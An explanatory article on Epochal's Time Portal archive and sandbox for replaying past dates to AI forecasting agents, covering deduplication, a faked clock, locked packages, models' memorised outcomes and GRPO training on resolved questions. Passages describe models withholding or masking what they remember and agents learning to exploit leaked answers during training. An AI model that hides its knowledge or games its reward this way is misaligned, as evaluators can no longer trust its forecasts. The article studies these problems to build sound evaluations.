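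量子位 reports that the single index made search about twice as fast, while 雷峰网 reports one doubling in speed from the storage rule and another from the vector search. These may be separate gains or different accounts of the same one. Neither outlet says how long a search takes, so "twice as fast" could mean a tenth of a second or ten seconds. A developer who plans to run thousands of agents, each making dozens of searches, would need to measure the search time.

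### Removing near-duplicates

News articles often appear in hundreds of places with small changes. 量子位 notes that the same report with a new headline and byline counts as a new page unless the archive recognises it as a copy. Copies take up storage, slow the search and crowd other material out of the results. Epochal therefore merges copies at different addresses and keeps a new version of a page only when the main text has really changed. It ignores changes to punctuation or to the border around the page. 雷峰网 reports that removing duplicates this way cut nearly half of the content.

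Epochal detects copies with MinHash, a method that the computer scientist Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find copied pages for the search engine AltaVista. It first cuts each text into overlapping runs of words. With runs of five words, the first run is words 1 to 5, the second is words 2 to 6, and so on. Call the sets of runs from two texts $A$ and $B$. Their similarity is the share of all the runs that appear in both:

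$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Computing $J(A,B)$ for every pair of pages in a large archive is impossible, so MinHash makes a short fingerprint of each page. A hash function turns each run of words into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. MinHash applies the function to every run in a page and keeps only the smallest number. Each distinct run in two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the pages share that number only if the run appears in both. The chance of a match is therefore $J(A,B)$. With 128 different hash functions, each page has a fingerprint of 128 numbers, and the share of numbers that match is a good estimate of how similar two pages are. Epochal rewrote this calculation in the programming language Rust, and 量子位 reports that each processor core now makes fingerprints about ten times faster.

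MinHash measures how much wording two texts share, so it can give a high similarity score to two articles that report opposite outcomes. For example, two versions of a 500-word article might differ only in whether "the Senate rejected the bill" or "the Senate approved the bill". Each version has 496 runs of five words, and the changed word appears in five of them. The versions therefore share 491 runs out of 501, a similarity of 0.98. A system that treats everything above 0.9 as a copy would drop the second version. Updates to match scores, vote counts or a status such as "pending" can be just as small, and forecasting questions often depend on them.

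When an archive drops a small edit to a page, an agent placed after the edit still reads the old text. For example, it might read that the Senate rejected a bill even though the page had since been corrected. This is worse than a missing page because the agent has no reason to doubt what it reads, though the old text doesn't reveal the future. 雷峰网 describes the test for keeping an edit as whether the main text has changed in substance, and neither outlet gives the threshold. A developer can check for dropped edits by opening pages with small but important edits, such as a change to a table of results, at dates just before and just after each edit.

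Merging copies of a story from different addresses can leak the future if the archive combines the text of one copy with the date of another. Suppose a news agency published a story on 14 October, and a local newspaper reprinted it on 27 October with an added sentence about the Senate's approval. If the archive merges these nearly identical texts by keeping the longer one under the earlier date, the agent on 15 October can read the outcome. Keeping the first text with its own date prevents this, and the agent loses only the reprint. Epochal never changes old records, which suggests that it keeps the first text, but the press accounts don't explain how the merging works.

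Removing copies also hides from the agent how widely a story was reprinted. A person who kept seeing the same story in different newspapers could tell that editors thought it was important.

### The sandbox

An agent that can run programs has ways of reaching present-day information besides search. The sandbox meant to block them is a microVM, a small virtual computer that starts quickly and has its own copy of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) describes how Replit, a company that runs its users' code online, also moved to isolated kernels, mainly for stronger security. Each microVM can also have its own date, whereas containers, the more common way of separating users' code, share the calendar clock of the computer they run on, so resetting the date for one resets it for all of them.

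雷峰网 describes four layers of control in Epochal's sandbox: the clock, the operating system, the package sources and the network.

Epochal sets the system clock in the kernel to the as-of date. If the agent runs the command `date`, it gets 15 October 2022, and programs that count the days to a deadline give the right answer. If the clock showed the real date, the agent could work out that the question was an old one, though not how the Senate vote turned out.

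Changing the clock can stop a program from opening secure websites, because the program checks that each site's certificate is valid on the current date. According to a developer's note in the code of *thundersnap*, an apenwarr.ca project for running Linux environments, a virtual machine whose clock started at zero could not validate certificates. A sandbox set to 2022 would reject a certificate issued in 2026. Time Portal must therefore supply certificates with suitable dates or turn the check off. Neither outlet reports which it does.

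**The operating system.** The version of Ubuntu, a widely used form of Linux, dates from the period, as do its libraries and command-line tools. Xian and colleagues point out that programs carry dates in their time stamps and version numbers. Programs can also contain facts about the world. Every Linux system has a file of time-zone rules, and its maintainers added Mexico's change within days of the Senate vote. If the agent asked the computer for the time in Mexico City at noon UTC on 1 July 2023, the rules current on 15 October 2022 would give 7 a.m., because they still have Mexico putting its clocks forward in spring 2023. Today's rules would give 6 a.m., from which the agent could infer that the bill became law.

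Choosing an Ubuntu version that existed at the time is not enough to prevent this. Ubuntu 22.04 came out in April 2022 but still receives updates, including new time-zone rules, so a sandbox that installs it today would contain information from after the past date. The original April release is safe but lacks six months of updates that a user in October would have had. The press accounts don't specify which updates the sandbox includes, but anyone with access can find out with the time-zone command.

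The earliest dates are harder to match. The archive starts in 1996, but Ubuntu was first released in October 2004, so an agent placed in 1998 can't have a version of Ubuntu from the period. Epochal may use an older form of Linux for those years, or an early Ubuntu with the wrong date. Using an early Ubuntu would leak very little, but it would make the sandbox easy to recognise as artificial.

**Package sources.** Programmers download ready-made software, called packages, with tools such as pip for Python, npm for JavaScript and apt for Ubuntu. Epochal locks all three to the as-of date, so the agent can install only what was available then. Otherwise, the agent could learn about the Mexican law by downloading the latest time-zone rules as a Python package.

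Such a lock can work through the package installer. npm has a setting that limits installation to versions released by a given date, and uv, a newer installer for Python, has a similar one. Neither outlet reports whether Epochal uses them. A date limit is much more reliable for packages than for web pages, because the main Python and JavaScript collections don't let an author replace a released version with different content under the same number, so the release date is accurate for the content. The limit is more likely to leave out a package that was available at the time, such as one that was popular in 2022 but that its author has since withdrawn, than to let in later material.

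The network layer sends all requests from the sandbox through Time Portal's gateway, whether the agent uses the download tool curl or a Python program. The gateway returns only material from before the as-of date. This is the most important of the four layers, because one open route to the live internet would give the agent access to current information, including today's newspapers. It would also let the computer contact a time server, as many systems do automatically, and correct its clock. The safe design is to block every request the gateway doesn't recognise, although this breaks some harmless programs.

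Programs that request data through Time Portal will often get nothing. Many websites provide figures at addresses that include the details of the request, such as a company's name and a range of dates, and a crawler is unlikely to have captured that exact combination. Some data services can supply past versions of their data themselves. CMU Delphi's *Accessing versioned data*, for instance, explains how to request public-health figures as they stood on a given day. An estimate for 1 May may change weeks later as more reports arrive, and the service returns the newest figure by default. A program that called this service directly could therefore give the agent the revised number unless it asked for the old version. The same request through Time Portal's gateway would return an old capture or nothing. A developer who needs such data can download the right version beforehand and give it to the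 agent.

The four layers control only the computer inside Time Portal. The agent's model runs elsewhere, on the developer's machines or an AI company's, and may have other tools. Many AI companies offer built-in web search with their models, and some add today's date to the model's instructions. If the developer connects an agent to Time Portal but leaves the built-in search on, the agent can look up the Senate vote without going through the sandbox, and Epochal can't prevent this.

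### Whether the agent can tell

雷峰网 writes that an agent in the sandbox cannot tell whether it is really in the past, and Constantin writes that the matching clock and software mean "agents cannot spot the trick". Neither reports that anyone tested this by asking the agents what date they thought it was. Epochal checked whether live and replayed forecasts were similar, which they could be even if every agent had recognised the replay.

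An agent may find clues that the as-of date is not the real date. The sandbox may show the name of a processor that went on sale later, or a kernel much newer than the rest of the system. A website's certificate may show that the gateway issued it. Pages that worked in 2022 may be missing, and interactive sites may not respond. If the as-of date is as distant as 1998, any current model can infer from its training data, without these clues, that the date is false, because no language model could search the web and write programs then.

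According to 雷峰网, Epochal hides the date because an agent that discovers the replay will stop reasoning from the evidence and use the answer it remembers from training. That is plausible, but memory can also affect forecasts when the agent hasn't discovered the replay. A model that treats 15 October 2022 as the current date may still give the Mexican bill a 97% chance, because training on text that contained the outcome raised its estimate. Hiding the date may reduce deliberate use of memory but do little about this effect. A developer can test whether hiding the date changes the forecasts by running the same questions twice and telling the agent in only one set of runs that the date is simulated.

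## Choosing questions and dates the model does not already know

An archive can control what an agent reads, but not what its model learned in training. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks that each asked which of two public companies would have faster revenue growth. The agents could read only filings from before the as-of date. Ye also asked the models behind the agents, without giving them any documents, for the revenues the companies later reported. Qwen3.8-27B came within 5% of the true figure in 49% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 84%.

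The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction (2026)* calls this parametric leakage, because the information is in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. 雷峰网 notes that Time Portal has not fully solved this problem. Whoever connects a model to it therefore has to deal with the model's memory, mainly by choosing the right questions and dates.

### How much models remember

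In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for economic figures, giving it only the name of each series and a date. The model's training text ended in October 2023. For dates from 1990 until then, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the US unemployment rate and 0.15 for GDP growth. For later dates, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95. Recall was better for recent years and for the shares of well-known companies.

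A model can benefit from a memory too faint to state. Zhang and Stadie treat a forecast affected by memory as a mixture of the honest forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, with weight $w$ on the outcome:

$$f = (1-w)\,p + w\,o.$$

The remaining error is $(1-w)(p-o)$, so the Brier score falls from $(p-o)^2$ to $(1-w)^2(p-o)^2$. If an honest forecaster would give an event 40% and it happens, the forecaster scores 0.36. A model with $w = 0.5$ forecasts 70% and scores 0.09. That is three quarters of the reduction it would get from knowing the answer, and its forecast still looks like an ordinary, careful one.

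Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same articles about past forecasting questions, except that one copy's articles stated the outcomes. One article per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 articles, far fewer than mention a national election, improved it by 0.063.

Models don't always use what they remember, though. In Ye's tasks, DeepSeek picked the right company 29 times out of 48, and it did no worse when Ye hid the companies' names. Neither model spent more of its research on the company it remembered better, so memory may not show up in a search log.

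One way to test whether a model is forecasting from memory is to see whether its forecasts repeat its recall errors. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation (2026)* applied this test to forecasts of the University of Michigan's consumer confidence index. The underlying model, gpt-6-luna, could recall the index to within 2.2 points on average, but its recall errors did not carry over into the forecasts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts (2025)* proposes testing whether a model's forecasts are more accurate on the items it is more likely to recall.

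These results suggest that memory doesn't spoil every old question, but a developer can't use them to identify which questions are safe. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model that fails to recall a fact under one prompt may still recall it under another.

### Using only what came after the cutoff

Ross Taylor of General Reasoning, an AI company, advises aligning the search date with the model's training cutoff. A later date is also safe, because the agent can read about the months in between. An earlier date is unsafe even if the outcome came after the cutoff, because the model may have been trained on news that the archive excludes. With a cutoff of 1 March 2026 and a search date of 1 January 2026, that could be two months of news.

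For that model, the clean period in early December 2026 is about nine months, or 2.5% of a thirty-year archive. The usable as-of dates cover even less, because each question also needs time to resolve. If $D$ months have passed since the cutoff and a question takes $h$ months, the as-of date can fall anywhere in a period of

$$D - h \text{ months.}$$

With $D = 9$, that gives eight months of dates for one-month questions, three for six-month questions and none for one-year questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that success at short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term ones.

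An older model has a longer clean period, meaning the time after its training cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.1, with a documented cutoff of March 2025, has about twenty months, while Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, has about ten. A developer comparing the two has to use questions from after January 2026. Training the older model roughly doubles the number of usable dates but means starting from a weaker forecaster.

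A short period also contains few independent events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American policy in 2025. If it assumes that one candidate will win the presidential election, it has about an even chance of doing very well on dozens of questions at once. They recommend testing over several separate periods with different as-of dates, but nine months is barely long enough for that.

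A model's stated cutoff may be wrong. Companies publish cutoffs to warn users that later information may be missing, and the date may not account for text collected for later stages of training. Paleka and colleagues tried a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is the latest its training could have ended. The developer should also read any standing instructions that come with the model. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

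A model's training text can also lack some kinds of documents from the months before its stated cutoff. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) searched the training text of the open model OLMo-2 for statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The latest it found were from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. The model may still know what the committee decided during that year, because the training text may include news reports of the decisions.

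Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff doesn't work as a check for memorised outcomes. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, then split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061, although none could have memorised an outcome. The earlier questions were easier because a model's training data is more informative about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later.

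Their alternative is to look for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, since general knowledge should go out of date gradually while memorised outcomes stop at once. Using older models' live forecasts for comparison, they found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant drop at their cutoffs, but the test could have missed effects of 0.05 or more. The test also needs many questions from both sides of the cutoff.

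### Telling the model to forget

The easiest way to use older questions is to tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments, 201 of which resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the newer questions were only slightly harder.

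Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 closed 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavy news coverage makes models memorize those outcomes more strongly.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Under the instruction, reasoning models kept 98.8% of their written reasoning free of later facts, but their remaining gap was larger than the other models' (0.097 against 0.067). Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. Its reasoning cited a historical rate of 10 to 20% and mentioned nothing from after the date, so a reader can't tell whether the lower figure came from judgement or memory.

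In economic forecasting, the instruction had almost no effect. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% for quarters after it. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, but there were only about five such quarters. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models false dates in requests for economic forecasts, and none passed the first test.

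Lower accuracy would not have shown that the instruction worked either. A model that remembers the answer can respond as if it doesn't, and its mistakes then reveal little about how it would forecast without that knowledge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make the same objection to retraining a model to forget, since it may only learn to withhold the information.

### Hiding names

A developer can also replace the names and dates in the documents so that the model doesn't recognise the case, but models are good at working out the originals. GPT-4o identified the company in every earnings call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, even with names, numbers, places and dates removed. It also recognised a call by Ethan Allen, a much smaller furniture company, and gave the correct quarter. In Ye's study, Qwen identified 66% of the companies from three masked passages each, and DeepSeek identified 79%.

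Masking is a poor fit for Time Portal because an agent can't search the web for a company whose name it doesn't know, and the developer would have to rewrite every page before the agent read it. Masking is more practical with a small, fixed set of documents, but then the agent doesn't practise finding its own evidence.

### Training models only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a certain date cannot have memorized later events. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models (2025)* describes how to build a series of such models, called ChronoGPT. The developers train a model on early text, then continue its training one year at a time, saving a version for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. A trainer could fairly ask the version whose training text ends in 2007 to forecast the events of 2008, including the financial crisis.

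*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models (2025)* checked such models by asking who won past US presidential elections. The 1999 version named Bill Clinton for 1992 and got none of the five later elections right. The check can't rule out smaller leaks, and the paper warns that the training text may include documents with wrong publication dates.

The main drawback of these models is their limited ability. The ChronoGPT models have about 1.55 billion parameters each, and those in DatedGPT, a similar series with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, have about 1.3 billion. Models that can carry out long research with tools are generally much larger.

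Larger date-limited models exist, but their training data ends long before the web began. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers treat a second world war as unlikely. daily.dev reports that a University of Zurich team is building Ranke-4B, a family of smaller models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Every page in Time Portal would be new to these models, but an agent built on one would first have to learn what a website is. In *Chronologic (2026)*, a test of how well models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie also scored far lower on knowledge questions than Gemini 3.7 Flash (22.6 compared with 98.2).

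For now, date-limited models are more useful for measuring other models' memory. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US GDP growth in that quarter was above 2%. They measured how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, which guessing would do half the time. A version of ChronoGPT whose training data ends in 2011 scored 60% on quarters from 2012 to 2024, apparently because it associated certain dates and periods with growth. A score above 50% therefore doesn't prove that a model remembers the outcomes. However, six of the seven modern models scored higher than date-limited models that could not have known the outcomes.

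### Questions that give away their answers

Even a model with no memory of an event may be able to infer the outcome from someone's choice of the question. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A developer testing models in 2025 would find it among the resolved questions. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no.

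The same selection can favour questions that resolve yes. Suppose 100 questions opened in March 2026, each asking whether some event will happen by the end of 2028, and five of the events have happened by December 2026. Only those five questions have resolved, all yes. An agent that always forecasts 100% gets a perfect score on them, although most of the 100 events may never happen.

Paleka and colleagues found this problem in published test sets. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues had selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of their questions had resolved early, as had at least 10% of those in a set by Tao and colleagues. The remedy is to select questions by their deadline and leave out those whose deadline is still ahead, even if the outcome is already known.

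Questions that a language model writes from later news articles have a different bias, because newspapers report what happened much more often than what didn't. One question in a set by Dai, Teehan and Ren asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the question suggests the answer. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the set is too specific in this way, though they call this a subjective judgement.

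They also measured how well a model could predict the answers from the wording of the questions alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without any news articles. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording helped much less on questions that people wrote before the event. On yes-or-no questions of this kind from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, DeBERTa was right 55% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

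Writing questions from later news also leaves out some that would have been reasonable to ask earlier. If a company closes in early 2025, newspapers soon stop writing about it, so a model working from their articles won't ask about its revenue that autumn. Someone in 2024 could have asked, and the answer would have been zero. Some developers add altered copies of their questions with the opposite outcome, which balances the answers but leaves many of the questions too specific.

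### Building a usable set

Suppose a developer in early December 2026 wants one-month questions for a model with a cutoff of 1 March 2026.

1. Set the earliest as-of date. A two-month buffer moves it to 1 May, which leaves about six months of dates for one-month questions. If the model came out after 1 May, its release date is safer.
2. Collect questions that people published before the outcome, with their original wording and opening dates. Remove personal ones, such as whether a user will lift weights today. Manifold resolved between 1,000 and 6,000 questions a month in late 2024, so the developer is more likely to run short of independent events than of questions.
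3. Keep every suitable question whose deadline has passed, whatever the outcome.
4. Give each question an as-of date after it opened and before the first public report of the outcome.
5. If more questions are needed, have a model write them from articles published before the as-of date, and look up the outcomes separately. Check a sample by hand, because automatic lookup gave the wrong outcome for 1 to 5% of questions in one set that Paleka and colleagues cite.
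6. Ask the forecasting model for each outcome with its search turned off. Remove any question where it states a fact from after the as-of date, but don't treat the rest as proven clean.
7. Train a small model on the wording alone, as in the DeBERTa test. If it does much better than guessing on questions it hasn't seen, rewrite or replace the ones that give it the most help.
8. Group questions that depend on the same event, so that one election doesn't count as fifty separate successes. Check the balance of subjects too, since Polymarket has many questions on sport and cryptocurrency prices.

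### What the older decades are still good for

Pages from before the cutoff are still valid evidence for questions about what happens after it. An agent placed in June 2026 can use thirty years of captures to find out how often similar bills passed or how a company described its earlier products before cancelling them. A long archive can therefore improve forecasts even when all the questions come from its last few months.

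The older pages also suit tasks whose answers don't depend on what happened next. Lopez-Lira and colleagues include extracting names, dates and reported figures among these tasks. They exclude judging which risks in a 2007 earnings call were important. A model that knows about the 2008 crisis may pick out the warnings that came true. Developers can also use old dates to check that the search and sandbox work, since that requires no forecast.

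One possible compromise is for agents to practice on old questions about obscure events. Models recall less about small companies than about large ones, and Zhang and Stadie's formula implies little distortion when a model has learned little about the outcome. But a developer can't confirm that a model has learned nothing about a particular event, so scores on such questions are weak evidence of forecasting skill.

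The archive's older decades would become much more useful with better date-limited models. If someone trained a capable agent only on text from before 2010, almost seventeen years of the archive would be new to it, enough to test forecasts five or ten years ahead.

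## Training a forecaster on replayed questions

Suppose a training question asks whether regulators will approve a merger by the end of September 2026, and the trainer already knows that they did. The trainer lets the agent research the question in a web archive fixed at 15 August 2026, then rewards the probability it gives according to the known outcome. The agent attempts the same question in several separate rollouts, and a program compares their rewards and adjusts the model towards the better attempts.

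Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, ran this loop on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The agent had up to ten turns per question and at most three searches. It could also read old versions of Wikipedia articles and financial data that stopped at the as-of date. For a forecast $p$ and an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0, the reward was

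$$r = 1 - (p - y)^2.$$

This is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better and a forecast of 50% always earns 0.75. An agent that gave no forecast earned 0.55, so guessing 50% was better than not answering. Each question had eight rollouts, for a total of about 17,000 over the training run.

The comparison between rollouts uses a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It measures each rollout against the average of its group, meaning all the rollouts on the same question. In a group of $G$ rollouts, the one with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

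$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Rollouts differ because a language model generates text partly at random. Suppose eight rollouts on the merger question give forecasts from 30% to 80%, with an average reward of 0.76.

| Forecast | Number of rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 0.51 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.64 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.84 | +0.08 |
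| 70% | 1 | 0.91 | +0.15 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.96 | +0.20 |

The program makes everything the model wrote in the 80% rollouts, including the searches, slightly more likely, and everything in the 30% rollouts less likely. If the regulators had refused, it would have done the opposite. A single question can therefore move the model's forecasts in the wrong direction. But if events of this kind happen 60% of the time, the upward and downward changes balance when the model's forecast is 60%, so the errors cancel out over many questions.

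### When the search finds the answer

Now suppose the search leaks, and all eight rollouts find a report of the approval and forecast 99%. Each earns a reward of 0.9999, which is also the average, so every advantage is zero and the eight rollouts don't change the model.

Groups with equal rewards also occur without leakage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a simulation of 6,000 tasks with groups of eight, in which the share of such groups rose towards 100% as the models mastered the tasks. In mathematics this rise is a sign of success, because a model that always solves a problem has no more to learn from it. A leaked forecasting question also produces equal rewards, but the model has learned only the answer to that question.

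The forecasts may not be exactly equal. If four rollouts forecast 99% and four forecast 98%, the advantages are plus and minus 0.00015, more than a thousand times smaller than the largest ones in the table. The update is still close to zero unless the trainer uses the original version of GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division turns these advantages into plus and minus 1. The leaked question then affects the update as much as a question without a leak, but it only trains the model to forecast 99% instead of 98%.

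The division also distorts forecasts when nothing leaks. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the target probability that it pulls the model towards. For a yes-or-no question with a large group of similar forecasts, the formula implies that the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. If the true chance is 80%, or 4 to 1, and the model correctly says 80%, training pulls it towards 16 to 1, or 94%. Once the model says 94%, the target rises to 64 to 1.

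Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this overconfidence in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, many of their model's forecasts were exactly 0 or 1, and 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Several later forecasting studies also leave out the division.

A partial leak is more harmful than a complete one because it rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose two of the eight rollouts find the report and forecast 99%, while the other six use the evidence available in August and forecast 40%. The first two get an advantage of +0.27, and the other six get −0.09. Training then favours whatever led to the report, such as searching for the decision by name or opening pages that their owners keep updating. These habits are useless on a live question, where the report doesn't exist yet. The model may also learn to treat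 a confident-sounding article as proof. One rollout that finds the answer is enough to affect its group of eight, so even if only 2% of rollouts find it, up to about 15% of groups are affected.

According to *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026), some trainers of search agents run every group and then discard those whose rewards are all equal. This common remedy for equal rewards doesn't help when the search leaks answers. It discards the questions whose answers every rollout looked up but keeps those whose answers only some rollouts looked up, so partial leaks make up a larger share of the remaining training data.

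The best direct evidence that leakage harms training comes from questions that contain their own answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions from news articles and found that over 40% of the ones they selected contained the answer. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, but training on the same number of questions with the leaks removed made it better. The researchers suggest that the model trained on unfiltered questions learned shortcuts. An agent that finds answers through search could learn them too, though this experiment didn't test that.

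Market prices cause a related problem. Old captures of betting sites show what the crowd thought at the time, which is legitimate evidence rather than a leak. But when Afifi and colleagues let models see the price, every model's forecast moved close to it and none reliably beat it. Rollouts that all copy a price of 62% get equal rewards, just like rollouts that all find the answer. Afifi and colleagues therefore hid the price during training, and anyone training in a large web archive would have to block archived pages that show it.

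### Perplexity's comparison of live and historical search

In November 2026 the AI search company Perplexity published a comparison of training with and without a date limit on search. It trained GLM-5.3 Flash on resolved Polymarket questions, using either live search or its own historical search, which is limited to a past date. About 90% of groups gave no training signal with live search, compared with about 25% with historical search.

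With groups of eight, live search would require about 80 rollouts for each group the model could learn from, compared with about 11 for historical search. The few useful groups from live search are also suspect, because some of their differences probably arose because some rollouts found the answer and others didn't.

The remaining 25% may not be leaks, since eight rollouts on an easy question may all forecast 2% without any leaked information. Mantic, the forecasting company, reports that ties are extremely unlikely in its training with groups of eight. Its model produces a curve of when an event might happen, and the forecast is a point on that curve, so two rollouts rarely give the same number. Rollouts will tie more often if the agent writes a round percentage instead.

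Perplexity also reports that the model's score rose from 0.77 to 0.80, while market prices scored 0.79. If the score is one minus the Brier score, as in Afifi and colleagues' reward, the model started only slightly above 0.75, the score for always answering 50%. The market's 0.79 would then suggest that the questions were hard. By comparison, Polymarket prices in the study by Turtel and colleagues would score 0.849 on this scale.

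The 0.01 margin is weak evidence that Perplexity's model beat the market. The unrounded difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 0.02. When Turtel and colleagues tested two trained models against OpenAI's o1 on 1,265 questions, a difference of 0.011 was statistically significant but one of 0.010 was not. By that standard, Perplexity would need well over a thousand test questions to show that its model did better than the market. A few hundred would probably be enough to establish the 0.03 rise from training.

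Leakage could also produce a margin this small. If forecasts without leaks score 0.79, finding the answers to one question in twenty would raise the average to 0.80. Training could also have taught the model to find leaked answers more often, in which case the rise from 0.77 would partly reflect better searching for answers. The model would also have an unfair advantage if its search included news from later in the day than the market price.

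The difference between 90% and 25% is much more convincing, because it is large and doesn't depend on the test questions. It shows that live search is a poor way to train on resolved questions. Historical search may still have leaks that this comparison misses, since a partial leak produces unequal rewards and the group is therefore counted as useful.

### Results from other training studies

No one appears to have published a result yet in which a model improved by training in Time Portal. Other studies have trained forecasters in similar but smaller environments, and three of those studies tested their models on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The table gives the models' Brier scores, where lower is better.

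| Study | Test questions | Trained model | Best untrained rival | Market or human forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 1,265 | 0.190 | 0.202 (o1) | 0.151 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 265 | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |
| DeepForecaster | 126 | 0.147 | 0.153 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 0.134 |

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called DeepForecaster. In all three studies, a fairly small trained model scored slightly better than much larger untrained ones, and none beat the crowd. Perplexity's result would be an exception, which is another reason for a larger test.

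Market prices are hard to beat. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, in which events with a forecast of 30%, for example, happened about 30% of the time. A model therefore can't beat the market just by correcting a general bias in the prices. Good calibration doesn't make the prices unbeatable, though, because a forecaster who always gives the average rate for a type of event can be just as well calibrated without knowing anything about the particular case.

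The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the questions differ in difficulty. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions on which the market price was between 10% and 90%. Their trained model finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and three other leading models, but forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25 and beaten all of them. Training did make the model's stated probabilities more realistic. The average gap between them and how often the events happened fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

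### Learning to search and learning to judge

A searchable archive lets an agent practise finding evidence as well as weighing it, but most earlier studies collected the evidence before training began. Turtel and colleagues gave their model a fixed set of headlines. Mantic stored the results of its research for each of about 10,000 questions and trained gpt-oss-120b to forecast from them. On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, its score rose by only 3 points.

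One weakness of Mantic's result is that the training questions ran until December 2025, while the test questions came from the second quarter of that year. Research for a training question from the autumn could have mentioned how events in the spring turned out, so training may have taught the model some of the test answers. Turtel et al. and Afifi et al. avoided this by testing only on questions later than those used in training.

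*AlphaBet* gives the clearest measure of how much search practice helps. Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air in the *Forecast-Dojo* environment, which Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built from 1,568 Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. The agent could search and read the articles and run programs. On events from March to May 2026, its Brier score fell after training from 0.731 (95% confidence interval 0.685 to 0.777) to 0.626 (0.574 to 0.677), and the intervals don't overlap. These scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they run from 0 to 2 and look worse than the ones in the table above.

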